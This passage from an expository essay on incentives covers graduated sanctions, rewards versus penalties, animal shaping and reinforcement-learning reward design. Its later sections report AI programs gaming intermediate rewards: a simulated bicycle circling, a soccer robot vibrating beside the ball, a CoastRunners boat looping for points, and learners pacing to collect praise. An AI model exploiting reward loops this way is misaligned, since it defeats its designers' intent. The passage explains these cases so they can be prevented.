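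The rising penalty also becomes harsh on honest people if the count never goes down. Suppose a herder never overgrazes but is falsely accused in 5 percent of seasons. Over 20 seasons, ignoring discounting, his expected total penalty is 0.19 under the rising penalty and 1.2 under the fixed one. After about 120 seasons, the expected total is higher under the rising penalty.

Harré suggests letting the count decay, and the speed matters. If each clean season takes one off the count, a herder can overgraze every second season without penalty. If taking one off requires ten clean seasons, he can do so only once every eleven seasons, and a false accusation will still usually disappear from his record before the next one if they occur about once every twenty seasons.

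Mild penalties also require close monitoring. If the herders detect only half of all breaches, an offender must be caught more than five times before overgrazing stops being worthwhile, which takes about twelve breaches. To deter overgrazing at that detection rate, a fixed penalty would have to rise from just over 1 to just over 2.

Harsh penalties may not help when users do the monitoring. Li and colleagues describe an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which an upstream farmer may steal water and a downstream farmer may pay to watch. Suppose stealing is worth 10 and watching always catches a thief. With a fine of 20, the upstream farmer is indifferent about stealing when the downstream farmer watches half the time. With a fine of 40, a quarter of the time is enough, so in equilibrium the downstream farmer watches less. The larger fine doesn't change how often the upstream farmer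 steals, because that depends on what the downstream farmer pays and gains by watching.

### Evidence from the laboratory and the archives

In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared graduated sanctions with strict ones in a laboratory game about a shared resource. Participants sanctioned each other under a system that was either imposed on them or one they had chosen. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that a system works better when people choose it.

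This result is compatible with that of Anderson and colleagues because the two experiments made different comparisons. Van Klingeren and Buskens compared rising sanctions with strict ones in groups whose members depended on each other, while Anderson and colleagues compared rising fines with falling ones. Together, the experiments suggest that the best schedule depends on the setting, but neither shows how well its result would hold in a village or a criminal court.

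Historical records give Ostrom's principle less support. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied the written rules of 24 long-lived commons, ten in the Netherlands and seven each in Spain and England. Some of the rules seem to follow Ostrom's principle closely. In 1621 the Dutch common of Exel fined people who had too many sheep 6 stuivers per sheep for a first offence and twice that for a second. In 1806 the fine for collecting manure on another Dutch common, Raalterwoold, was 2 guilders the first time, 6 the second and 12 from the third time on. In Coevorden in 1617, anyone who kept grazing unbranded animals after two fines lost the animals.

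Such rules were rare, however. The share of graduated sanctions was 7 percent in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and zero in England. In the Netherlands and Spain, more than half of the rules had no written sanction at all. In the Dutch common that used graduated sanctions most, a quarter of them dealt with three problems: unbranded horses, badly buried animals, and neglected fences and ditches. All three posed an immediate threat to crops or livestock.

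Many commons varied penalties by factors other than the offender's record. About a quarter of the sanctions in Spain depended on the circumstances or the person, so the same offence might carry a heavier penalty at night than by day, or for an official than for an ordinary user. At Raalterwoold in 1704, sworn members who failed to report illegal grazing or sod-cutting owed four times the offender's fine.

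De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom's followers have assumed. But the archives contain only formal rules, and the mildest step of a graduated system may be a quiet word from a neighbour, which would have gone unrecorded. An assembly could also have let first offenders off a fine that looks fixed on paper. Since all 24 commons lasted a long time, the study can't compare them with commons that failed. The study does show that a common could survive for centuries with few or no written penalties that rose with repeat offences.

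### The price of redemption

A penalty that never ends has a drawback even when nobody makes a mistake, because a herder who has already set off permanent retaliation has no further reason to hold back. Religions that threaten sinners with the loss of the afterlife have the same problem. A person who has already lost it may as well go on sinning. Forgiveness would give him a reason to stop, but if it is easy to get, the threat no longer prevents the first sin.

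In *The Price of Redemption*, Coşgel and Miceli (2018) show that a suitable penance, treated as the price of forgiveness, can deter people from a first sin and also give those who have sinned a reason to stop.

Suppose a believer values the afterlife at 100 and an ordinary sin at 20. One day she gives in to a temptation worth 120. If her sin can never be forgiven, nothing will now deter her from ordinary sins. If forgiveness requires a penance with a burden of 30, she will do it to recover the 100, and afterwards she again has something to lose. The same penance also deters others from ordinary sins, because its burden is greater than the 20 they would gain. The burden must therefore be greater than the gain from an ordinary sin but less than the value of the afterlife the sinner recovers.

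With weaker belief, there may be no penance that would deter her and that she would still accept. If she values the afterlife at only 15, she will refuse any penance large enough to deter a sin worth 20. A single free pardon would at least give her 15 to lose, which is enough to deter minor sins. This fits Coşgel and Miceli's conclusion that penance works only if belief is strong, and that free redemption may be optimal if belief is moderate. They use the model to discuss the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences and the Protestant doctrine of predestination, which was partly a reaction to those sales.

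Outside religion, the value people place on a clean record motivates them as the afterlife motivates believers. A driver who needs her licence for work will take a long course to get it back, while someone who seldom drives may not bother.

### Grading by record and by seriousness at once

Raising the penalty with each conviction can weaken marginal deterrence. In the earlier town example, person A prefers theft to robbery only if the fine for robbery is more than 1,500 above the fine for theft, and the maximum fine is 2,000. To keep that gap, the courts must limit the total rise in either fine to less than 500, however many convictions someone has. If the fine for theft rises from 100 to 400 and then to 1,000, the gap on a third conviction is at most 1,000, and A goes back to robbery.

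California's three-strikes law is an extreme case of escalating penalties, as it set the same minimum term for most third-strike felonies. Licence points can have a similar effect, because a driver one point short of a ban loses their licence whether the next offence is minor or serious.

*Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* bases its warning about this conflict on an extension of Emons's model. Falling penalties don't avoid the problem. If the fine for a first theft takes everything a person owns, the fine for a first robbery can't take any more, and after either one no further fine can deter him. A court can still increase the punishment somewhat for people whose fines have reached the limit by adding a different kind of penalty, such as a driving ban or a prison term.

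## When do rewards work better than punishments?

A village could pay herders who keep their flocks small instead of fining those who overgraze. A payment of 10 creates the same difference in payoff between the two choices as a fine of 10. But the village must pay every herder who complies, whereas it only has to fine those who don't, so the cheaper option depends on how many comply.

### Counting rewards and penalties

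Suppose 100 people face an incentive of 10, and each penalty costs the authority as much to carry out as the offender loses.

| Share who comply | Cost of rewards | Cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10 = 50 | 95 × 10 = 950 |
| 50% | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| 95% | 95 × 10 = 950 | 5 × 10 = 50 |

More generally, if a reward costs the authority r, a penalty costs it q, and a share x of people comply, rewards are cheaper when x × r < (1 − x) × q, or

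x < q / (r + q).

If locking someone up costs 30 and the equivalent reward costs 10, rewards are cheaper as long as fewer than 75 percent of people comply. If the penalty is a fine that offenders can pay, the authority collects money instead of spending it, and rewards are never cheaper.

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) quotes an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs gifts from only 5 percent of the population can print the donors' names in a programme, but trying to punish everyone else would be silly.

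The incentive also changes how many people comply. If a penalty deters everybody, the authority never has to carry it out, while a reward that persuades everybody costs 1,000 every time. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about threats in general. But people have to believe the threat, and an authority that can afford only ten penalties can't credibly threaten 95 offenders.

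### Rewarding first and punishing later

Suppose the authority has a fixed budget of 100 for rewarding or punishing a group of 100 people. If 5 people comply, it can give each of them a reward of 20 or impose a penalty of about 1 on each of the other 95. If 95 comply, it can give each of them a reward of about 1 or impose a penalty of 20 on each of the other 5. The authority therefore creates the largest difference in payoff between complying and not complying if it rewards those who comply when fewer than half do, and punishes those who don't when more than half do.

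Chen and colleagues derive this policy in a model of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. People meet in random groups of five, and each either puts 1 into a common pot or keeps it. The pot doubles and the five share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.4 of the 1 she put in, so she would be 0.6 better off keeping it. Over time, people copy whichever behaviour earns more.

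An authority can spend an amount d per person, or 5d per group, on rewards shared among the contributors or on penalties shared among the rest. When a share x of the population contributes, the average reward for a contributor and the average penalty for a non-contributor are

d × (1 − (1 − x)⁵) / x and d × (1 − x⁵) / (1 − x).

The reward is larger when x is below one half, and the penalty is larger above it. At one half, each is about 1.94d. The incentive under the switching policy is weakest at that point and must exceed 0.6 there, so d must be more than 0.31. The table compares this with rewards or penalties alone.

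| Policy | Budget per person to get from no contributors to everyone | Budget per person to keep everyone contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Penalties only | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Rewards, then penalties | 0.31 | 0.12 |

In a group of five, a budget of 0.12 per person is enough to maintain cooperation with penalties because a lone offender faces a penalty equal to the whole group's budget, 5 × 0.12 = 0.6. A reward budget as small as 0.12 per person can attract the first contributors, but each contributor's reward becomes too small as more people join.

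The switching point depends on how much each unit of spending achieves, but not on the budget or on how much the pot grows. If a unit spent on penalties takes 1.5 from an offender and a unit spent on rewards gives a contributor 1, the switch should come when about 38 percent contribute.

Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 people on a grid, each playing with their neighbours. With a budget of 0.22 per person, rewards alone produced scattered clusters of contributors. When the authority switched to penalties wherever enough neighbours contributed, these clusters grew until everyone contributed. If one person then stopped contributing, restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties, because the authority had to keep paying nearly everyone.

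The policy requires the authority to know how many people comply. In a small group, people who look ahead may also keep compliance just below the switching point so that the rewards continue.

Penalties may also work better where most people already comply. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulated a grid on which some players pay to fine neighbours who don't contribute. Some of these punishers doubled both the fine and their spending on it, in one version when at least half the group contributed and in the other when fewer than half did. Punishers eliminated free-riding with a basic fine about 15 percent lower in the first version. They spent less where free-riders dominated and more at the edges of cooperative areas, where a neighbour was more likely to change.

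Varying the severity of punishment among punishers doesn't help by itself. In *A double-edged sword* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2015), punishers who spent different amounts on fighting crime generally reduced it no better than punishers who all spent the same amount, except when the temptation to offend was low.

### What the budget leaves out

The amount an authority spends on an incentive is a poor measure of its effect on social welfare. Rewards and prison terms both cost the state money, but a reward benefits its recipient while a prison term harms the prisoner. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compare rewards and punishments by adding up everyone's payoffs and subtracting what the authority spends.

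Suppose 80 percent of spending on either kind of incentive reaches its target. To give someone a reward of 10, the authority spends 12.5, and society loses 2.5. To impose a penalty of 10, it also spends 12.5, but the offender loses 10 as well, so society loses 22.5. Society therefore loses less from rewarding everyone who complies than from penalizing everyone who doesn't, as long as fewer than 90 percent comply. However, rewarding costs the authority more than penalizing once more than 50 percent comply.

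Nguyen and colleagues prove a more general result for a population that moves at random between cooperation and defection. When rewards and penalties are equally efficient and equally strong, rewards produce more welfare if that efficiency is above a threshold, which is only about 9 percent for 100 people. In their simulations, the best penalty was often zero. To find a case where some punishment was worthwhile, they had to assume that cooperation brought 25 times as much benefit as it cost.

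However, the calculation covers only periods when some people cooperate and others don't. When everyone cooperates, rewards cost the most and penalties cost nothing. In the example with 100 people, rewards would then waste 250 per period. A society that expects full cooperation to last a long time therefore has a stronger case for penalties than the theorem implies.

### When the cheapest scheme uses both

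An authority with a fixed budget switches from rewards to penalties as compliance rises. A principal who deals with one agent may need both at once. *Costly Rewards and Punishments* (Xu Lee, 2019) studies principals who can't collect fines and must use punishments that also burden them, such as a parent who has to supervise a grounded teenager.

Suppose an apprentice produces good work 40 percent of the time if he doesn't try and 80 percent if he does, and the effort of trying is as bad for him as losing 4 units of reward. For trying to be worthwhile, good work must leave him at least 10 units better off than bad work, because trying raises his chance of the better outcome by 40 percentage points. His master can give him a reward or assign unpleasant chores. Each unit of reward costs her 1 to provide, and each unit of unpleasantness costs her 1 to supervise.

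| Scheme | Good work | Bad work | Master's average cost | Apprentice's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Punishment only | 0 | −10 | 2 | −6 |
| Both | 6 | −4 | 5.6 | 0 |

Punishing bad work by 10 and giving no reward for good work costs the master least, because an apprentice who tries rarely does bad work. But he would leave if he could get 0 elsewhere. The master can keep him by raising both consequences by 6, to a reward of 6 and a punishment of 4. He has the same reason to try, because good work still leaves him 10 better off than bad work, and this costs her less than using only a reward.

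The best mixture of reward and punishment depends on what the apprentice could get elsewhere. If he could get 4 or more, the master would use only rewards, and if he could get no more than −6, she would use only punishment. Xu Lee suggests that this helps explain why governments rely more on punishment than employers do, since it is harder to leave a country than a job. But governments can also collect fines, which are cheaper than rewards whether or not people can leave.

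A mixture of rewards and punishments can also be best when nobody can leave but the principal can't commit to keeping her word. A parent and a child can illustrate this, with numbers from one of Xu Lee's examples. A good school report is worth 32 to the parent. Effort lowers the child's payoff by 1 and raises the chance of a good report from zero to 15 percent, so the consequences of a good and a bad report must differ by about 6.7 to motivate the child.

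The child has good reason to doubt a promised reward of 6.7. Once the good report arrives, the parent saves 6.7 by breaking the promise. The child will then never try again, but all that future effort, net of the rewards, is worth only 3.8 to a parent who values each term half as much as the one before. A reward of 3.6 combined with a punishment of 3.1 creates the same difference of 6.7, and the parent has enough reason to carry out either one.

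This argument assumes that the child never trusts the parent again after a broken promise. If the child's trust recovered, the parent would lose less by breaking a promise, so even these smaller rewards and punishments might not be credible.

### Laboratory comparisons

In the experiments, participants usually pay to reward or punish one another. In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) paired people to divide $2.40. A proposer suggested a split, and nobody met the same partner twice. Depending on the version, the responder could then pay to increase the proposer's earnings, pay to reduce them, do either, or do neither. The option to reward had little effect on offers when it was the only one available. The option to punish alone had some effect, and having both options had a large effect. The threat of punishment may discourage very selfish offers, while the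 hope of a reward may encourage proposers to offer more than the minimum.

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, found a similar advantage from combining rewards and punishments in groups of four. Each member received six tokens per round. A token earned its owner 10 cents if he kept it, or all four members 5 cents each if he put it in a group account. After ten rounds, the groups played ten more, in which members of most groups received six extra tokens per round. They could keep these or, depending on the version, use them to reward or punish others. Each token used this way raised or lowered the recipient's earnings by 10 cents.

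Each version of the experiment had nine groups. Before any rewards or punishments were available, average contributions fell from 53 percent of tokens in the first round to 44 percent in the tenth. The option to reward raised contributions at first, but they later fell below those of groups that could neither reward nor punish. The option to punish kept contributions above those of the same comparison groups. Punishment reduced earnings at first, because every token spent on it cost the group 20 cents. It increased earnings only in later rounds, when the threat of punishment seemed to be enough to sustain contributions. Groups with both options contributed and earned the most.

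Rewards may have failed partly because of the experiment's design. Sefton and colleagues hid players' identities, so nobody could return a favour to the person who had rewarded them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that people keep giving rewards when they can recognise each other, but give fewer over time when they can't tell who rewarded them. Rewards in Sefton and colleagues' experiment also only moved money from one member to another. If a reward had given the recipient more than it cost the giver, as a useful favour often does, it would have increased the group's earnings directly.

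*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, is a meta-analysis of many experiments of this kind. A review of research on shared resources, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, cites this meta-analysis and another as showing that both rewards and punishments can increase cooperation. The review finds that neither is clearly better across the individual studies, some of which favour punishment and others rewards.

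The experiments only partly support the policy of rewarding first. Participants tend to start with rewards and move to punishment, but Chen and colleagues point out that they usually switch when contributions are falling. In the model, the switch should come when contributions have risen. In several experiments, punishment also prevented complete free-riding better than rewards did, the opposite of what the model predicts. The comparison isn't exact, since these experiments involved peers or team leaders and the model describes an institution with a fixed budget.

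### When people punish the wrong person

Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that low contributors sometimes punish high contributors. Most estimates put such punishment at 5 to 25 percent of all spending on punishment, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that the share varied greatly between groups of participants and reached 50 percent in some.

Punishing contributors weakens deterrence, as wrongful convictions do. In a group with two contributors and two free-riders, punishment no longer deters free-riding if half of it falls on the contributors.

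Groups could prevent this by voting on whom to punish, but Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that people contributed less under both majority and unanimous votes than when individuals decided alone. The groups often failed to agree, so free-riders escaped punishment. The same happened with rewards.

A threat is also weaker if people dislike carrying it out. Across two experiments reported in *The (un)willingness to reward cooperation and punish non-cooperation* (Molenmaker, 2017), people punished less often and less heavily than they rewarded. In one experiment, students in Leiden watched two people do a task and could then spend coins to change one person's earnings by three times the amount spent. The difference between punishment and reward was larger when the task was to contribute one's own money than when it was to avoid taking too much from a common pool. Molenmaker's explanation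 is that people are reluctant to harm others even when the harm does more good overall.

### A bonus or a forfeited bonus?

An employer can promise workers 100 at the end of the week if they meet a target, or give them 100 at the start and take it back if they miss it. The workers end up with the same money either way. But if losing 100 bothers them twice as much as gaining 100 pleases them, as theories of loss aversion suggest, the bonus they could lose should motivate them more. Expectations can turn a withheld reward into a punishment. In Xu Lee's example, workers who expect good conditions will experience a lack of free smoothies as a punishment.

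In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List (2012) tested the two descriptions at a Chinese factory. Both kinds of bonus raised productivity, but teams that stood to lose a provisional bonus produced about 1 percent more than teams that stood to gain the same amount. The difference is worthwhile because changing the wording costs almost nothing, but it is much smaller than one might expect from doubling the incentive.

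Ferraro and Tracy (2022) combined the available studies in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*. Presenting a bonus as something workers could lose raised productivity by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary) in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.02 standard deviations in field experiments. They found signs that laboratory studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Their own laboratory experiment produced an effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

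Most workers in that experiment preferred the ordinary bonus. The gain in productivity was detectable only among the roughly 20 percent who preferred the forfeitable one. An employer who imposes forfeitable bonuses on everyone may therefore have to pay more to attract workers, without getting more work from most of them.

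## Why reward intermediate steps, and how does it go wrong?

An employer who offers a bonus for good work assumes that the worker already knows how to do it. But a dog that has never touched a cupboard handle with its nose can't earn a reward for doing so, however large, so the trainer has to start by rewarding something the dog already does.

### Skinner's shaping

According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), B. F. Skinner first trained an animal by hand in this way in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He and two colleagues on a wartime project taught a pigeon to swipe at a ball. Skinner recalled that the sight so impressed one of the colleagues, Keller Breland, that he gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially (reprinted in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

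In shaping, the trainer rewards the nearest approximation to the target behaviour that the animal already produces, and then raises the standard. Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* (1951) explains how to get a dog to touch a cupboard handle. The trainer first pairs a clicking noise with food until the click itself works as a reward, because even a one-second delay between the act and the reward destroys much of the effect. The trainer then rewards any movement at all, later only turns towards the cupboard, then steps towards it, and finally movements that bring the nose closer to the handle. Skinner says this usually takes even a beginner no more than five minutes.

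Another of his exercises shows why the standard has to move. To get a dog to hold its head high, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above that line. Suppose the dog's head is 50 cm up on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the target is 80 cm. If heights follow a bell curve, the head reaches the target about once in a billion movements, so a trainer who waits for that will almost certainly never give a reward. But about one movement in six goes above 55 cm. If rewarding those movements raises the average to 55, one in six will then go above 60, and the trainer can keep moving the line up in this way until the sixth line, which is at the target height.

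Rewards can only reinforce behavior that already occurs. If the trainer leaves the line at 55 cm until the average reaches 65, about 98 percent of movements earn food, so the dog has little reason to go higher. If the trainer instead starts with the line at 65, only about one movement in 740 earns food, and the dog may stop trying. Skinner warns that a dog can lose what it has learned if the trainer withholds rewards for too long, and advises going back a step when this happens.

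Pear and Legris, in *Shaping by automated tracking of an arbitrary operant response*, showed that shaping doesn't depend on a human trainer's judgment. Their computer tracked each pigeon's head and rewarded the bird for moving it closer and closer to an invisible sphere 3 cm across. All three birds learned quickly. Choosing where to begin may be harder to automate. Staddon, in *Teaching*, stresses that a teacher has to find something the student already does that can lead to the target behavior.

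A standard may also need adjusting after the animal has learned the behaviour. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes an experiment in which Skinner and a colleague rewarded a pigeon for a peck only if it had waited at least three minutes since the last one. A hungry pigeon pecks sooner, so it misses the reward and gets hungrier. A pigeon that earns slightly too much food pecks less often, earns even more and eventually stops pecking. The experimenters kept one pigeon responding for 1,500 hours by changing the required wait whenever its earnings drifted.

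Shaping can also happen by accident. In Skinner's example, a busy mother answers only her child's loud calls. The child gets louder, she gets used to the new level, and soon she responds only to even louder calls. Like the dog's trainer, she has raised the standard step by step, but towards behaviour she doesn't want.

### The cost of a sparse reward

A computer program faces the same difficulty as the untrained dog when its reward is sparse, meaning that the reward comes only when the task is complete. Suppose a lock opens after the right sequence of n moves, each either left or right, and the program finds out only at the end whether the sequence was right. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so a program that guesses at random needs 2ⁿ attempts on average.

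Now suppose a light comes on after each correct move. The program can work out the first move, keep it, and go on to the second. It makes at most one mistake at each position, because if left is wrong, right must be correct.

| Moves in the sequence | Average attempts without the light | Average mistakes with the light |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 15 |

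Without the light, each extra move doubles the average number of attempts. Remembering failed sequences helps little, since it only halves that number. With four possible moves at each point instead of two, a sequence of ten moves takes about a million attempts.

The search takes so long because a single wrong move spoils the whole attempt. Some sparse rewards are easier to find. In a corridor, a robot can undo a wrong move by stepping back, and one that wanders at random reaches a charger 20 squares away in about 400 moves on average. Intermediate rewards are therefore most useful in tasks that require a long run of correct choices.

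### A bonus for every step forward

A robot is in a corridor of three squares with a charger at the end. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 10 and ends the task, moving carries no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.9. The obvious intermediate reward is a bonus b for every step towards the charger, including the last, with no penalty for a step back.

When the robot stands next to the charger, one more step earns 10 + b. If it steps back instead, it gets nothing for that move, but it earns b when it steps forward again, and it can repeat this forever. The return from pacing back and forth is

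0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b.

Pacing is therefore better when 4.74b > 10 + b, which means when b is above about 2.7.

| Bonus per forward step | Return from reaching the charger | Return from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 23.7 |

The threshold is the same for a robot at the far end of the corridor, because it earns the same two bonuses on its way to the last square, whatever it does once it arrives. Repeated bonuses of 3 can outweigh a reward of 10 that the robot can collect only once.

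The safe size of the bonus depends on the discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, pacing is better with any bonus above about 0.2. At factors below about 0.62, no bonus makes pacing worthwhile, because the next bonus is discounted too heavily to justify stepping back for it. But such heavy discounting also greatly reduces the value of a distant goal. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 10 that is 20 moves away adds only about 0.00002 to the return.

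A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. If the robot has ten moves and doesn't discount future rewards, any bonus makes it worth pacing for six moves before entering the charger on the ninth.

A small penalty for each move does not stop an agent from repeating moves to collect a bonus. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 at its goal and loses 1 per move. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, repeating these two moves forever earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

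Skinner's dog can't exploit such a loop. Once it stands beside the cupboard, walking towards the cupboard no longer earns food, so it gains nothing by walking away and coming back. The robot's designer, by contrast, still rewards meeting the early standard. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures to intermediate rewards that don't equal the change in a potential function, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is.

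### A bicycle, a football and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They borrowed the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning rewards on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and completing the other half without being punished. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

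Ng and colleagues describe a soccer-playing robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. The researchers had used the game's score as a proxy reward without adding a bonus of their own, assuming that a high score meant racing well.

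In all three cases the program scored well on the rewards it received. These anecdotes can't show how often intermediate rewards go wrong. Circling is also easy to spot on a screen, and people may be slower to notice failures that look more like normal behaviour.

### How people reward a learner

The designers of the bicycle and the soccer robot made a similar mistake, although they knew how their programs learned. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that ordinary people make it almost every time, and they suggest that this is because people use rewards to communicate. A dog owner who gives a biscuit for each step towards the house may be trying to tell the dog that it is going the right way, rather than to reward the step itself.

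To compare these two uses of rewards, they modelled two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as reward and tries to maximise its return. An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher has in mind. It assigns each possible policy π a probability according to Bayes' rule,

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(feedback | actions, π).

Such a learner starts in the corridor with no idea whether the teacher wants it to go left or right. It assumes teachers reward correct moves 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 10 percent of the time. After one reward for moving right, it is 90 percent sure that right is correct, and after a second it is about 99 percent sure. It would learn almost nothing by going back for a third reward, so it carries on to the charger.

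Ho and colleagues call a series of actions a positive reward cycle if it brings the learner back to where it started with a positive total of discounted feedback. A reward-maximising learner may repeat such a cycle forever, while an action-signalling learner has no reason to.

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice, avoiding the four flowerbed tiles. The dog could also go up, up, right, down, down and left, which would take it through the flowerbed and back to the start. If a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, the dog earns 4 points on this loop for the three steps along the path and the step out of the flowerbed. It loses 2 for the two steps into and through the flowerbed, so it gains 2 points per loop.

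### Single steps and improving dogs

In the first experiment, 39 online participants each judged 24 single moves, one for every combination of tile and direction. Each move came from a different dog, so participants couldn't react to a dog's earlier behaviour. They gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild but uncomfortable shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Feedback for the six-step loop totalled 1.20 on average.

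That total assumes that scolding and praise cancel out, which participants might not have believed. So Ho and colleagues also asked them whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Going by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would prefer to nothing.

Fifteen participants more or less marked moves as right or wrong, but another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this pattern from either account of teaching. They suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. With these rewards, a reward-maximising dog could earn praise on every step by walking back and forth along the path.

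The labels on the scale made little difference. In a second version with 80 people, half chose among shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half chose among degrees of scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback with at least one profitable loop, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

Skinner's method requires a teacher to withdraw rewards as the learner improves, which isn't possible when judging isolated moves. In the next experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight simulated days. Unknown to them, the dog followed a script, so it improved whatever they did. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. The dog still earned 0.67 on average for the loop.

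A longer version, with 41 people and seven perfect days in a row, gave a weaker result. The loop yielded an average of 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Participants were still rewarding correct steps at about 0.43 on the scale, so shorter loops may still have yielded a net reward. Teachers do seem to withdraw rewards as a learner improves, but much more slowly than a trainer following Skinner would.

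### Dogs that exploit their teachers

The last three experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, divided among six learning programs. Four maximised reward in different ways, and two treated feedback as signals. Teaching lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the experiments and, in the other, as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

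Participants generally managed to teach all six programs to stay on the path. They were much more successful at getting the action-signalling programs to the goal than the reward-maximising programs, which often paced along the path and collected praise. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder to teach. For example, programs that could plan ahead using a map of the garden generally did worse than programs that learned each move by trial and error.

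Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps backward or into the flowerbed. This feedback eventually taught every program the whole route, including those that treated feedback as signals. Human participants didn't switch to anything like it, even when they could see the dog pacing. They didn't reduce their rewards any faster for the programs that exploited them, and in one experiment they gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead.

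The results are strong evidence that people create loops and are slow to remove them, but weaker evidence that people intend their rewards as messages. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create loops by mistake, as Randløv and Alstrøm did. A participant might therefore have meant to offer an incentive and failed to foresee the pacing. It is harder to explain in this way why participants kept rewarding the dog as it paced, but ten short days may not be long enough for a beginner to work out what has gone wrong.

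The treats were also free for the teachers. An employer who found a worker collecting the same bonus repeatedly would have a reason to look into it, but Ho and colleagues did not study teachers who have to pay for rewards. They also didn't test how real dogs or children interpret praise. They suspect that both can read it as a message, since otherwise the way people usually teach them would work badly. The Haifa parents may likewise have treated the fine for lateness as a message from the owner.

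### Changing the learner instead

If people naturally give feedback as a message, one solution is to build programs that interpret it that way. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found such programs easier to teach. Another solution is to make a program maximize only immediate rewards, so that it never steps back to earn a bonus later. But then it can't use what it learns about later rewards to choose its earlier moves.

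A program that treats feedback as a message also depends on how much its teacher knows. It infers the route the teacher has in mind and does not search for a better one. That is acceptable for a dog in a garden, where the owner can see the way to the house, but it is a serious limitation when a designer uses reinforcement learning to find a solution that nobody knows yet. In that case the program has to maximise reward, and the designer has to make sure that it cannot gain net reward by repeating a loop of intermediate steps.

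## When do intermediate rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A robot gains nothing by walking back and forth if every step back costs it what it earned by stepping forward. In 1999, Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for setting intermediate rewards. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the robot then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

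F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes which policies are best, and that no other kind of bonus for moves is safe in every environment.

Take the corridor of three squares again, with a reward of 10 for reaching the charger at the end and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the squares have potentials of 0, 4 and 8, and the charger has a potential of 0.

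| Move | Ordinary reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 | 3.6 |
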